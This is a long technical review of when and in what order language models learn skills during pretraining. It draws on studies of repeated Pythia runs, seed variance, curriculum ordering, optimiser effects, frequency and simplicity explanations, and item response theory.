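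On some challenges, accuracy started high and then fell almost to zero. A model can do well on one of these by always preferring a word like "she" to one like "herself". A model that still relies on word frequencies can therefore score well without knowing the rule, then score worse as its predictions become more sophisticated. Using an emergence point would therefore date the skill to when the model was furthest from having it.

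Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tracked learning in GPT-2 small using pairs of sentence openings that call for different continuations. They measured how far the model's next-word predictions for the two openings diverged, rather than scoring its accuracy. An untrained model makes nearly the same predictions for both, so the first clear divergence marks the start of learning.

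The model first learned to distinguish verbs that need an object from verbs that don't, within about 100 training steps. Next it learned to separate classes of verbs by meaning, so that it predicted a recipient after "give … to the" and a place after "walk … to the". It learned relative clauses, as in "the person that they sold the land to", at around 1,000 steps or later. Three runs with different random seeds followed the same sequence. In each case, the model treated a whole class of verbs alike before, or at the same time as, it learned how individual verbs differ.

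Jian and Manning used one architecture and one language, and they say that the order could reflect how common each construction is. Their sequence also ends within 2,000 steps, or about a billion tokens at roughly half a million tokens per step, so all of it would fall before the first or second checkpoint of a trillion-token run in the study by Liu and colleagues. Because the two studies cover different stretches of training, neither can confirm the other's order.

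### Comparisons with children

Children acquire grammar in a fairly regular order, so they are a natural comparison for language models. *Language acquisition* studied 48 GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. Every model finished above chance on 64 of the 96 grammatical and semantic tests. For each model, the researchers ranked those 64 tests by when the model reached 90% of its own final accuracy (a relative threshold). The average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.74. This is higher than most of the relative-threshold correlations in the later study of skills, as one would expect, since the models had identical recipes and the ranking excluded unlearned tests.

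The researchers compared the models with children using three tests, which correspond to three stages observed in 54 Hebrew-speaking children: simple sentences, questions and relative clauses. In 46 of the 48 models, the three skills emerged in the same order as in the children. Three skills can emerge in only six orders, so random orders would have matched in about eight models. But the 48 models were all trained with one recipe, so they are far from 48 independent tests. The experiment adds one match on a list of three, which any recipe with a stable order had a one-in-six chance of producing.

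The match between children and models is also weaker than it sounds. The children had to produce the constructions in their own speech, while the models only had to make English verbs agree with their subjects. The models passed the relative clause stage by using a shortcut, and they never rose above chance on relative clauses when another noun between the subject and verb differed from the subject in number.

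The experiment's finding that models learn these skills in parallel also conflicts with Jian and Manning, who found that skills start to appear at different points in training. The testing interval may explain some of the conflict, because the earlier researchers tested every 100 steps and counted improvement within the first 300. By then, two of the three abilities in Jian and Manning's study had already begun to appear. The late start of relative clauses is harder to reconcile, but the different measures may account for it.

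More recent work on vocabulary gives little support to the parallel with children. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports that adding the order in which language models learned particular words did not improve predictions of the age at which children learn them, compared with a baseline that used each word's frequency, concreteness and grammatical class. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports the further difference stated in its title. Language models may well share an order with one another, but it would be unwise to fill gaps in our knowledge of that order with what is known about children.

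### Larger models, mixtures of experts and diffusion

There seems to be no comparable test of skill order across families for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Some newer work covers longer training or more model sizes. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports scores for 54 checkpoints of one open model over 4.19 trillion tokens, about four times the span that Liu and colleagues examined. Scores improved on every benchmark, at different rates. Because the paper covers a single run, it can't show whether another model would gain skills in the same order. Some of the tests also have just 50 questions, so one answer changes the score by two points.

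*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) compares three sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It ranks seven benchmarks by a measure of how many dimensions the model's internal representations effectively use. The ranking was identical in the two smaller models, and in the largest only two adjacent benchmarks swapped places (a rank correlation of 0.96). Since the measure isn't accuracy and the models share their data and architecture, this is weak evidence about whether different families learn tasks in the same order.

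Mixture-of-experts models divide parts of the network into many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Research on their checkpoints has studied specialisation rather than the order in which skills appear. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) traces which neurons matter for each subject area in two such models, OLMoE and OpenMoE. In OLMoE, neurons were already specialised by subject after 20 billion tokens, and this specialisation stayed about as strong, although many of the individual neurons changed. This research doesn't establish whether these models learn tasks in the usual order.

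Cheng and colleagues trained a model on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic before training it on ordinary text. It reached an average of 80% on their 17 tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model trained without the logic. The gains were particularly clear in word forms, reading comprehension and composite tasks, and such uneven gains seem likely to change the order of some skills. Cheng and colleagues measured speed and accuracy but did not compare the orders.

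Diffusion language models give the best reason to expect skills to emerge in a different order. Ordinary language models write from left to right, while diffusion models start from a masked or scrambled sequence and can fill it in in any order. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, trained small models of both kinds to find a path through a star-shaped network. Several arms lead out from the centre, and the model has to name each point on the path from the centre to a given endpoint.

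A left-to-right model has to work out the whole route in advance to choose the correct arm at the first step. The diffusion models learned to fill in the path from the end backwards, where each point has only one possible predecessor. As the networks grew, the left-to-right models needed far more examples than the diffusion models. When Trainin and colleagues asked both for the path in reverse, the difference disappeared.

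If a third task is harder than tracing a path backwards but easier than planning it forwards, a left-to-right model would tend to learn it before path-finding and a diffusion model after. The experiment used small models trained on one artificial task at a time, so it doesn't demonstrate this reversal in a general language model. A direct way to look for it would be to give the 91 tasks to checkpoints of a diffusion model and a left-to-right model trained on the same text.

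## How much the order varies between runs of the same recipe

A number called the random seed determines a language model's starting parameters and usually also the order of its training text. Models trained with the same recipe but different seeds can learn skills in different orders. A difference in order between two families is therefore weak evidence about their recipes unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of one recipe.

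Liu and colleagues didn't test two runs of any recipe, so their average correlation of 0.81 can't be compared with the correlation between runs of the same recipe. Modest random variation between runs could account for all the disagreement they found. If each pair of tasks had an 11% chance of appearing in its less common order in a run, two runs of the same recipe would disagree on about 20% of pairs (2 × 0.11 × 0.89), which is roughly the share of inversions that a correlation of 0.81 implies.

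Two studies of small models give a rough idea of the real figure. The 48 GPT-2 models in *Language acquisition* differed only in their seeds, and their orders correlated at 0.74 on average. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five models with 124 million parameters each and tracked their predictions of a million tokens. They counted a token as learned once the model had covered half the distance from random guessing to its best prediction. The learning times correlated at 0.84 between runs. Neither figure can be compared directly with 0.81, because both studies used relative thresholds and neither used the tasks behind that number. But both suggest that chance causes a good part of the disagreement between families.

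### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Chance can also determine whether a model learns a skill at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models of each size that differed only in their random seeds. One task was to count from one number to another. The models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60, with 250 seeds for each model size. Another task was to add long numbers and write the answer backwards. For this, the models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each size.

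At many model sizes, the scores formed two clusters (a bimodal distribution). Some models could handle the longer problems, others mostly failed, and few fell in between. The share of successful runs grew gradually as the models got larger.

A graph with one run per size can make this gradual change look sudden. In the counting task, the scores for seed 93 jumped at a certain size, while those for seed 205 rose fairly steadily with the same recipe. The researchers picked these two seeds as the most extreme examples. They also point out that a seed number has no consistent meaning across sizes, so each point on such a graph is in effect a new random draw. The graph shows a jump when the run at one size falls in the failing cluster and the run at the next size falls in the successful one.

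Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. To avoid repeated pretraining, they took finished Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mix of news and questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the 80 models with half a billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. The groups thus differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format rather than in how well they knew the subjects. Models with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around 25% or higher.

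In a grammar task, models learned to turn statements into questions. Most of the six-layer models scored 100% on the test, but some scored 0%. The failing models had learned to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, which gave the right answer in every training example but not in the test.

The two peaks remained when the researchers measured loss on the task instead of accuracy, so the scoring rule didn't create them. Overall training loss had a single smooth peak across 80 seeds, so it would be hard to tell from overall loss alone which skills a run had failed to learn. But most of these tests require a model to go beyond its training examples, and seeds may matter less for more ordinary skills.

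### How chance inverts two skills

In this invented example, two developers use the same recipe, and each trains a small, a medium and a large model. The table gives the probability that a model of each size learns each skill.

| Skill | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Reversing a list | 10% | 50% | 100% |

Bracket matching is the easier skill at both sizes where the two differ. If the outcomes are independent, a developer has a 49% chance of seeing bracket matching emerge at a smaller size than list reversal, a 16% chance of seeing list reversal emerge first, and a 35% chance of seeing both emerge at the same size. The probability that the two developers find opposite orders is therefore about 16% (2 × 0.49 × 0.16). Outsiders might then look for an explanation in the developers' data or architectures, although these are identical.

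With 100 runs at each size, the success rates would come close to those in the table, and both developers would almost certainly find the same order. Inversions would also be rarer if the skills shared a component, because a model that had learned one would be more likely to have learned the other.

### Fifty runs of Pythia

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public set of repeated runs. It extends the Pythia family to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 published checkpoints per run. The seed changes both the starting parameters and how the training text is divided into batches.

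The runs went through similar phases at similar times. Scores began to rise above chance around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. By step 10,000, the models' internal representations held nearly as much information about grammar and meaning as they ever would. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the models gradually settled on their final answers.

The researchers also sorted the checkpoints into five states according to summary statistics of the parameters, such as their average size. Nearly all runs passed through these states without returning to an earlier one. In the models with 160 million parameters, the second change of state came at step 18,000, give or take 800 steps. The timing varied much more in the 410-million-parameter models, where the second change came at step 35,000, give or take 24,000, even with the two most unusual runs excluded.

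Those two runs had sudden spikes in loss and sharp drops in accuracy. They left the usual sequence of states long before their scores fell, but predicting final performance reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. They were the only outliers among the fifty runs, but both were among the ten at the largest size. Someone who trained a single model of that size would have had a one-in-five chance of a misleading result.

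Runs with similar scores also answered many questions differently. Agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice answers settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. On questions with four equally popular options, two seeds would therefore give the same answer about 62% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing, since many of the questions are hard for models this small.

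### Why phases are steadier than skills

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same Pythia runs to study single skills. In one test, the model had to complete a repeated string of numbers. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten seeds learned it at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

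The probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The model's attention changed at the same time, so that it drew on different earlier tokens. When the researchers copied attention patterns from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, they recovered most of the improvement. They conclude that the model has to find a pattern that picks out a few relevant tokens among many, and that how long this takes depends partly on luck. A companion post, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), compares attention heads, the components that learn these patterns, to lottery tickets, and larger models usually have more heads.

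The clearest evidence about order comes from an artificial task in which a model computes 16 output bits, each from three of the 16 input bits. The model learned the outputs abruptly, in an order that varied between seeds. The outputs are about equally hard, so the task doesn't favour any particular order. Skills that differ greatly in difficulty should change order less often. Baherwani and colleagues don't report how often their language tasks changed order between seeds. They also tested single prompts, and abilities emerged at different times on different prompts for the same task, so a score averaged over many prompts would probably vary less between seeds.

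Phases can be stable even though the timing of individual skills varies, because phases reflect the average of many skills. If a model learns 1,000 skills and the timing of each varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of 20%, the average timing varies by only about 0.6% (20% divided by the square root of 1,000). The phases that Michaelov and colleagues found are averages over tens of thousands of words.

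In the study by Chang and colleagues, the five runs' predictions correlated above 0.95 at any checkpoint after step 1,000, but the times at which the runs learned particular tokens correlated at only 0.84. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports a similar pattern in four runs of one small model. Their overall internal structure was much the same, but one part of it went through a stage in two runs that did not occur in the other two.

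Skills that rely on rare material may vary the most in their place in the order. Chang and colleagues found that models learned frequent tokens more consistently across runs, and *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) found that models with different seeds agree more reliably on common words.

It isn't clear whether chance matters less in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence* reports that larger models with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones did not. In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab trained variants of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose outputs also became more similar over time. But the largest models in *PolyPythias* were the least regular, and models whose outputs end up similar may still have learned their skills in different orders.

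### Forecasting emergence in a single run

A run that learns every skill 20% more slowly than another still learns them in the same order. Skills change order only when a seed delays some more than others. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* examines two developments whose timing shifts together, induction (the mechanism for copying) and the simpler attention pattern that comes before it.

The study trained 30 two-layer Transformers on an artificial language using the same recipe. Induction emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so the slowest run took 1.31 times as long as the fastest. The simpler pattern emerged first in all 30 runs, typically 975 steps before induction, and runs that learned it earlier also tended to learn induction earlier (rank correlation 0.977). The training loss ranked the runs equally well, but only about 50 steps before induction emerged.

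The gap of 975 steps depended on the recipe. It more than doubled when the researcher halved the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) or the batch size. The ratio between the two times varied less. Over 80 runs with various recipes, the earlier signal typically appeared 84% of the way to the step at which induction emerged. The study therefore forecasts induction at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the signal appears (the "anchor time"). For example, a signal at step 5,000 gives a forecast of steps 5,550 to 6,800.

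This interval covers the whole range seen in the 80 runs, so the researcher had to test it on new ones. They fixed the interval before training five models at a new learning rate, and all five fell within it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an interval that contains only 55% of runs would still contain all five about once in 20 attempts.

The signal can also give false alarms. In a language designed to make the simpler pattern useful in its own right, the signal appeared in all ten runs where the researcher had blocked induction. Requiring an early sign of copying behaviour at the same time removed these false alarms.

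The study covers one ability in very small models, and it depends on knowing which internal mechanism comes first. According to the paper, researchers don't know this for most capabilities of concern, which limits the study's use for the warning signs that safety policies need. A developer that trains a large model only once also has no repeated runs to calculate an interval from.

### What one run per family can show

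Independent random variation between runs makes orders look less alike, so a high correlation between single runs from different families is good evidence that the families share much of their order. Averaging repeated runs would probably show more agreement. A standard correction divides the correlation between families by the correlation between runs of the same recipe. If runs of the same recipe correlated at 0.85, an observed correlation of 0.81 between families would imply an underlying correlation of about 0.95. If they correlated at 0.98, the underlying correlation would be only about 0.83, and most of the disagreement would come from real differences between the models.

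A single run of each recipe cannot show that the difference in recipe caused a particular inversion. If the order of two tasks is a coin toss under both recipes, one run of each will produce an inversion half the time. With three runs of each, the chance that all three runs of one recipe give one order and all three runs of the other give the reverse is one in 32. That may be strong enough evidence for a pair of tasks chosen in advance, but not for a search through all 4,095 pairs in a set of 91 tasks. If the order were a coin toss for a tenth of those pairs, about 13 would show this pattern by chance.

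A single run is also poor evidence that a recipe can't produce a skill. The plain-language summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* warns against judging what models of a given size can do from just one model.

Researchers could measure the missing baseline without training new models. Liu and colleagues tested Pythia 410M on 91 tasks, and nine more runs of that model are public, so researchers could give the same tasks to all ten runs. Larger models would be harder to study. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten 7-billion-parameter models that differ only in their starting parameters, but the checkpoints are not public.

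## Why different models might share an order

There are three main explanations for why models from different families learn many skills in a similar order. A skill may need other skills as parts, so the model learns the parts first. Skills that help with more of the training text may come earlier because the model gets more practice at them. Training may also find simple functions before complicated ones. All three could be true at once, but they imply different results when a developer changes how a model is trained.

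### Prerequisites

A composite task, such as translating a word and then reversing it, seems to require both skills first. If it does, every model will learn the two skills before the composite task, whatever its training data.

*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph to show which skills help a model learn others. An arrow runs from skill A to skill B if a model that trains on an equal mixture of both needs no more data in total to learn B than a model that trains on B alone. Since only half of the mixture covers B, this happens only if the examples of A make up for the missing examples of B.

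One test used logic puzzles in which each variable is defined by the one before it, such as "m has the same value as b" and "b has the opposite value to y". The third skill was to give the value of the third variable in the chain. A model with 125 million parameters learned this in 35.9% fewer steps when trained on the first three skills together than when trained on only the third. The dependency between these skills matches the logic of the task, because the third value follows from the first two.

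In three-digit addition, a model learned to give the ones digit of a sum in 32% fewer steps when it also practised the tens digit, although the ones digit doesn't depend on the tens. An arrow in the skill graph therefore shows only that practising one skill helps with another, not that the second requires the first. Arrows can also run both ways. When Chen and colleagues sorted one set of instructions by type, the graph had 97.4% of all possible arrows. Nearly every type helped with nearly every other, so the graph doesn't imply an order for learning them.

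Capability B depends on capability A only if a model can't learn B without A, however many examples of B it sees. Researchers could test this by withholding the training data for A or disabling the mechanism behind it, then checking whether B still emerges. Seeing A emerge first in ordinary training doesn't establish dependence, because A may just be easier or more common in the data.

A skill can also be part of a task's definition without being part of how a model does the task. A pupil can memorise that seven eights are 56 without adding anything up. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, show this with artificial tasks in which the answer to each "child" task combines the answer to a "parent" task with one more calculation. The network learned the parent tasks first when child tasks appeared only 1.1 times as often in the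 training data, but it learned most of the child tasks first when they appeared five times as often. The tasks were the same in both cases, so the network must have found a way to answer the child tasks without first solving the parent tasks. Such shortcuts might explain some of the cases in Liu and colleagues' study where composite tasks emerged before their components.

### Frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, or quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. Some quanta help with more predictions than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. In their model, the k-th most useful quantum helps with a fraction

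p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

of predictions, where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes all the fractions add up to 1. Once a model has learned the first n quanta, the loss it could still remove is proportional to n^(−α). Overall loss therefore falls along a smooth curve, as in a scaling law, even though each skill arrives suddenly.

A model can learn more quanta if it has more parameters or trains for longer. Either change takes it further along the same sequence, so capabilities should appear in the same order across model sizes as they do within a training run. This assumes that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, which isn't true in the earlier example of Morse code and story characters, where the two orders were opposite.

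Suppose a model learns a skill once it has seen 100,000 passages where the skill helps. Knowing how to sort a list helps once in every 10,000 tokens of code, and knowing countries' currencies helps once in every 50,000 tokens of prose. The table shows when two invented models learn these skills.

| | 5% code, 95% prose | 40% code, 60% prose |
|---|---|---|
| Useful passages for sorting, per billion tokens | 5,000 | 40,000 |
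| Useful passages for currencies, per billion tokens | 19,000 | 12,000 |
| Model learns sorting after | 20 billion tokens | 2.5 billion tokens |
| Model learns currencies after | 5.3 billion tokens | 8.3 billion tokens |

The order reverses once code makes up more than a sixth of the data. Two skills that help only with prose would keep their order, because adding code makes both rarer by the same factor. So if frequency is the main cause, changing the data mixture should mostly reverse the order of skills that draw on different kinds of text.

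Michaud and colleagues estimate α at 0.083 from the Pythia models. At that value, the 100th skill is only about 1% more useful than the 101st, while the 10th is nearly 150 times as useful as the 1,000th. A small change in the data could therefore swap skills that are close together in the sequence without changing the broad order. That would fit the high correlations and many inversions between model families, although the other explanations could produce the same pattern.

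The best evidence for the frequency explanation comes from artificial tasks. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles that differed in how often they appeared, and the networks learned them roughly in order of frequency. Minniti and colleagues used 64 equally complex puzzles and found a correlation of −0.80 between a puzzle's frequency and the time it took to learn. By the earlier conversion, this correlation means that about a fifth of pairs were learned out of frequency order, even though frequency was the only planned difference between the puzzles.

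*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that models trained on real text learn common tokens before rare ones, and general prose before mathematics and code. But common tokens also tend to appear in simpler patterns, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

How much longer a rarer skill takes to learn can depend on the optimiser. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the popular optimiser Adam to train a network on two puzzles, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer one took only about twice as long to learn. In their simplified mathematical model, the delay is proportional to rarity under plain gradient descent. Under an optimiser that uses only the sign of each adjustment, the rarer skill never takes more than about twice as long, however rare it is. The common skill still comes first in both cases, but when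 the delay is smaller, the order reverses more easily if the common skill is also the harder one.

How examples are spread through the training text can matter as well as how many there are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes experiments with artificial sequences in which models learned to use examples in their prompts only if the training data presented related items in bursts and included many rare classes of item.

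### Simplicity

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. It often fits a simple function first and adds detail later, a tendency called simplicity bias. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) distinguishes several forms of this bias. A network may learn straight-line relationships before curved ones, slow variations before rapid ones, or simple statistics of its data, such as averages, before more intricate ones. The last form applies best to language models, because the frequencies of single words and short sequences are simple statistics of text, and Michaelov and colleagues found that models of three architectures learn these frequencies first.

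The clearest proofs concern deep linear networks, which have several layers but can compute only linear functions. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes the two-layer case. If the parameters start near zero and the training steps are tiny, the network learns the patterns that link inputs to outputs one at a time, strongest first. The wait before it learns a pattern is inversely proportional to the pattern's strength, so a pattern four times as strong has a quarter of the wait. A pattern's strength depends partly on how often it occurs in the data, so frequency and simplicity aren't separate causes in these networks.

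*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that two-layer networks with small weights have a simplicity bias, without assuming any special structure in the data. However, the proof doesn't identify which features the network learns, and it doesn't apply to a full-sized Transformer.

The optimiser can change the order. Muon, which DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V4, rescales each update so that it is about equally large in every direction. Dragutinović and colleagues show that a simplified version of Muon makes a linear network learn all patterns at the same speed. The weakest patterns then finish first, the reverse of the order under gradient descent. The time each pattern takes is proportional to the square root of its strength, so a pattern of strength 4 takes twice as long as one of strength 1.

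In one experiment, researchers trained image networks on handwritten digits, adding a single bright pixel whose position gave away the answer. Networks trained with the Muon optimiser began to exploit the pixel earlier than those trained with ordinary gradient descent, which relied on the digit's shape for longer. If the same happens in language models, two developers with identical data and architectures could see capabilities emerge in different orders because they chose different optimisers. This is still a conjecture, because the experiments used small networks and toy tasks. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) found that small networks relied entirely on the simplest useful feature across several architectures and optimisers, which suggests that the choice of optimiser may matter less, but the paper predates Muon.

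"Simple" is hard to define for real tasks. A programmer can reverse a word with one line of code, while translation needs thousands of stored word pairs. Yet the models that Liu and colleagues tested learned to translate and mostly failed to reverse words. This is less surprising for a network that reads tokens instead of letters, but ranking the two tasks by program length would have given the wrong order.

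*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes more technical approaches. One is to sample a network's parameters at random and see which functions come up most often. Another is to work out which functions an infinitely wide network would fit most readily. These approaches can rank mathematical functions for a given architecture, but they don't show whether naming a currency is simpler than forming a plural. Liu and colleagues make a similar criticism. If a task is called simple because models learn it early, its simplicity can't explain why they learn it early.

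### Combining the three

Minniti and colleagues combine all three causes in one approximate formula. The time T that a model needs to learn a skill is

T ∝ κ/p,

where p is the fraction of examples that need the skill and κ is how hard the skill is to learn given what the model can already do. Learning a useful part of a skill lowers κ. A true prerequisite is the extreme case, since the skill is out of reach until the model has it.

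Suppose one skill is three times as hard as another but five times as common in the training data. It takes 3/5 as long to learn, so models learn it first. If a different data mixture makes it only 2.5 times as common, it takes 1.2 times as long, so models learn it second. A different optimiser or architecture could also reverse the order, even with the same data, by changing how hard each skill is to learn. The order is safe from both kinds of change only if the first skill is a true prerequisite for the second.

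If this is right, model families share an order largely because their developers make similar choices. Most train Transformers on large amounts of web text, so both p and κ are similar across companies. The order could vary more where these choices differ, for instance when developers choose particular skills to strengthen in post-training.

### Changing what models see and when

Researchers could separate these causes by changing one part of the training setup and keeping the rest the same. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they rarely do this for training data at a realistic scale because it is expensive, but some smaller experiments come close.

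Cheng and colleagues trained models on formal logic before ordinary text. All the models in their experiment were then trained on the same kind and amount of text, so differences in how often skills appear in that text can't explain the results. The model that began with logic averaged 87.4% on 17 simple tasks, compared with 77.3% for a model that skipped the logic stage. A model that began with a similar amount of sorting and set operations scored 76.8%. Something specific to the logic training evidently made later skills easier to learn, as the prerequisite explanation would suggest, although the experiment doesn't show that any skill was impossible without it.

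In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on the same data in different orders. The models had 14 million to 410 million parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted by one of three scores: the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, and how varied the verbs are. They also trained models with a billion parameters on the shuffled text and on the text sorted by verb variety.

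Sorting the training text from low to high verb variety improved accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average on one type of sentence, in which a word like "what" stands for a verb's missing object. The gain was largest in the smallest models and absent at 410 million parameters. Sorting from rare words to common ones reduced accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points on average. Sorting by the age at which people learn words had no consistent effect on grammar.

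All the models saw the same passages, so if skills depended only on the number of useful examples, the models should have had the same skills at the end of training. In small models, the sequence evidently mattered too. When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb sequence for a model with 31 million parameters, it lost much of its advantage on general benchmarks.

This effect may come from the type of text rather than the difficulty of its words, because sorting by word frequency also moved text from programming sites towards the start of training and general web pages towards the end. The differences could also be partly luck, since Elgaar and Amiri picked out the grammar tests with the largest differences, and most model sizes had only one run per sequence. On one of these tests, the model with 70 million parameters scored 34 points lower with frequency-sorted text than with shuffled text,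 while the model with 160 million scored 17 points higher.

The smallest models passed through the same sequence of internal states however the training data was sorted, though they spent different amounts of time in each. But the accuracy figures come from the end of training, so they show that data order can help or harm particular abilities, not how often it reverses the order in which those abilities emerge.

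### From a small model to a large one

If large models struggle with the same skills as small ones, a developer could use a cheap model to plan the training of an expensive one. Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested this with Pythia models in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*. They set a target for each of five skills and measured how much training a model needed to reach all five. A program called LogFloor checked the scores after each round and gave more of the next round's data to the skills furthest below their targets.

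The researchers recorded the sequence of data mixtures that LogFloor chose for a model with 70 million parameters, then reused it to train a model with 12 billion. They first trained the large model on an equal mixture for three rounds so they could match its progress to a point in the small model's run. From that point, they followed the recorded sequence.

On bAbI, a set of simple reading puzzles, this saved an average of 30.9% of training tokens per run compared with training on all skills equally, though the 95% interval is wide, from 4.6% to 50.9%. The total saving over eight runs was 39.4%, or 37.6% after accounting for the small model. The eight runs with equal training used only about 825,000 tokens altogether, while pretraining a Pythia model takes about 300 billion. These were short bursts of training on chosen skills, so the result may not hold for a whole pretraining run.

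Choi and colleagues tested how much order matters using questions from five academic fields in MMLU. Following a sequence of training mixtures derived from one small model saved 60.3% of training rounds in total. Using the same mixtures in reverse order saved 6.0%, and using their average throughout saved 10.3%. Order mattered less on bAbI, where the correct sequence saved 35.1% of tokens and the average mixture saved 20.1%, but the reversed sequence still failed to reach the targets in two of eight runs.

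### Teaching order and natural order

The recorded path is a teaching order, which is a sequence of training data that someone chooses to reach a goal efficiently. The experiment doesn't show that small and large models learn skills in that order naturally, meaning when nobody adjusts the data to the model's progress.

The best teaching order can even be the opposite of the order in which a model naturally learns. Suppose a model that trains equally on algebra and history would reach its history target long before its algebra target. LogFloor would give algebra most of the data because it was lagging, so the model might reach the algebra target first. The best teaching order would then begin with algebra. Reversing that order could waste data on history early on, but this wouldn't mean that models naturally learn algebra before history.

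The best teaching order also depends on the goal. Chen and colleagues used their skill graph to choose training data and reached a lower average loss across skills than with random sampling. When Choi and colleagues applied the same method to the goal of getting every skill above a target, it needed 7.8% more tokens than equal training.

The LogFloor experiments provide some indirect evidence about natural order. At matching stages of training, the two skills furthest below target in the small model were nearly always the same two as in the large one. The average overlap was 93%, compared with the 40% expected by chance with five skills. It was just as high between runs with different random seeds, so it didn't depend on which runs were paired. But LogFloor was adjusting the data for both models, and both belong to the Pythia family. Results were less consistent between architectures. A path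 from a Qwen Transformer worked well for a Mamba model, but paths from Mamba to Qwen gave mixed results.

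## When a single ability scale implies a single order

If a single number captured everything a language model can do, models from every family would gain abilities in the same order. Some would need more training than others to reach a given level, but none would learn a hard skill before an easier one. Statisticians who design exams for people have worked out when this reasoning holds, and researchers now apply their methods to language models. They have plenty of data on finished models, thousands of which have answered the same benchmark questions, but few developers publish checkpoints saved during training.

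The research deals with two kinds of order. An emergence order is an order of items, meaning the order in which models become able to answer questions or do tasks as they improve. An order of models is a ranking from worst to best, as on a leaderboard. Evidence about one kind of order isn't always evidence about the other.

### Guttman scales

A Guttman scale is a list of items on which anyone who solves an item also solves every easier one. Suppose the items, from easiest to hardest, are copying a word, forming its plural, translating it and solving a three-step sum. If a model solves exactly two of them, they must be copying the word and forming its plural. Right and wrong answers to four items can form 16 patterns, but only five fit the scale. On a 100-item scale, two models that each solve 60 items must solve the same 60.

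Suppose every checkpoint in every family fits the same scale. At the first checkpoint where a model can translate, it can also form plurals, so that ability emerged then or earlier. This is true in every family, so no two families can learn the two abilities in opposite orders. The argument works even if a model later loses some abilities.

Real answers rarely fit a single order perfectly. A model makes a Guttman error when it solves an item but fails an easier one. Loevinger's H measures the fit as H = 1 − F/E, where F is the number of errors and E is the number expected if the items were unrelated. Suppose 80% of models solve one item and 50% solve another. If the items were unrelated, 10% of models (0.2 × 0.5) would solve the harder one and fail the easier one. If 4% do, H is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6.

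Models fail some benchmark items because the items are flawed. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) presents a method for finding items with wrong answer keys, inconsistent grading or ambiguous wording. On a test of one ability, models that do well on one item should tend to do well on any other. For each pair of items, the method fits the rising curve that best predicts results on one from results on the other, and it flags items with a weak or negative relation to the rest. If the key marks a wrong option as correct, the strongest models fail the item and it looks harder than it is. Success on it can then seem to emerge late, or never, in every family.

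### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

A Guttman scale leaves no room for luck. Item response theory (IRT) replaces its strict rule with probabilities. The simplest version is the Rasch model:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

- P is the probability that a model answers the item correctly.
- θ (theta) is the model's ability.
- b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale as ability.
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718.

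A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above.

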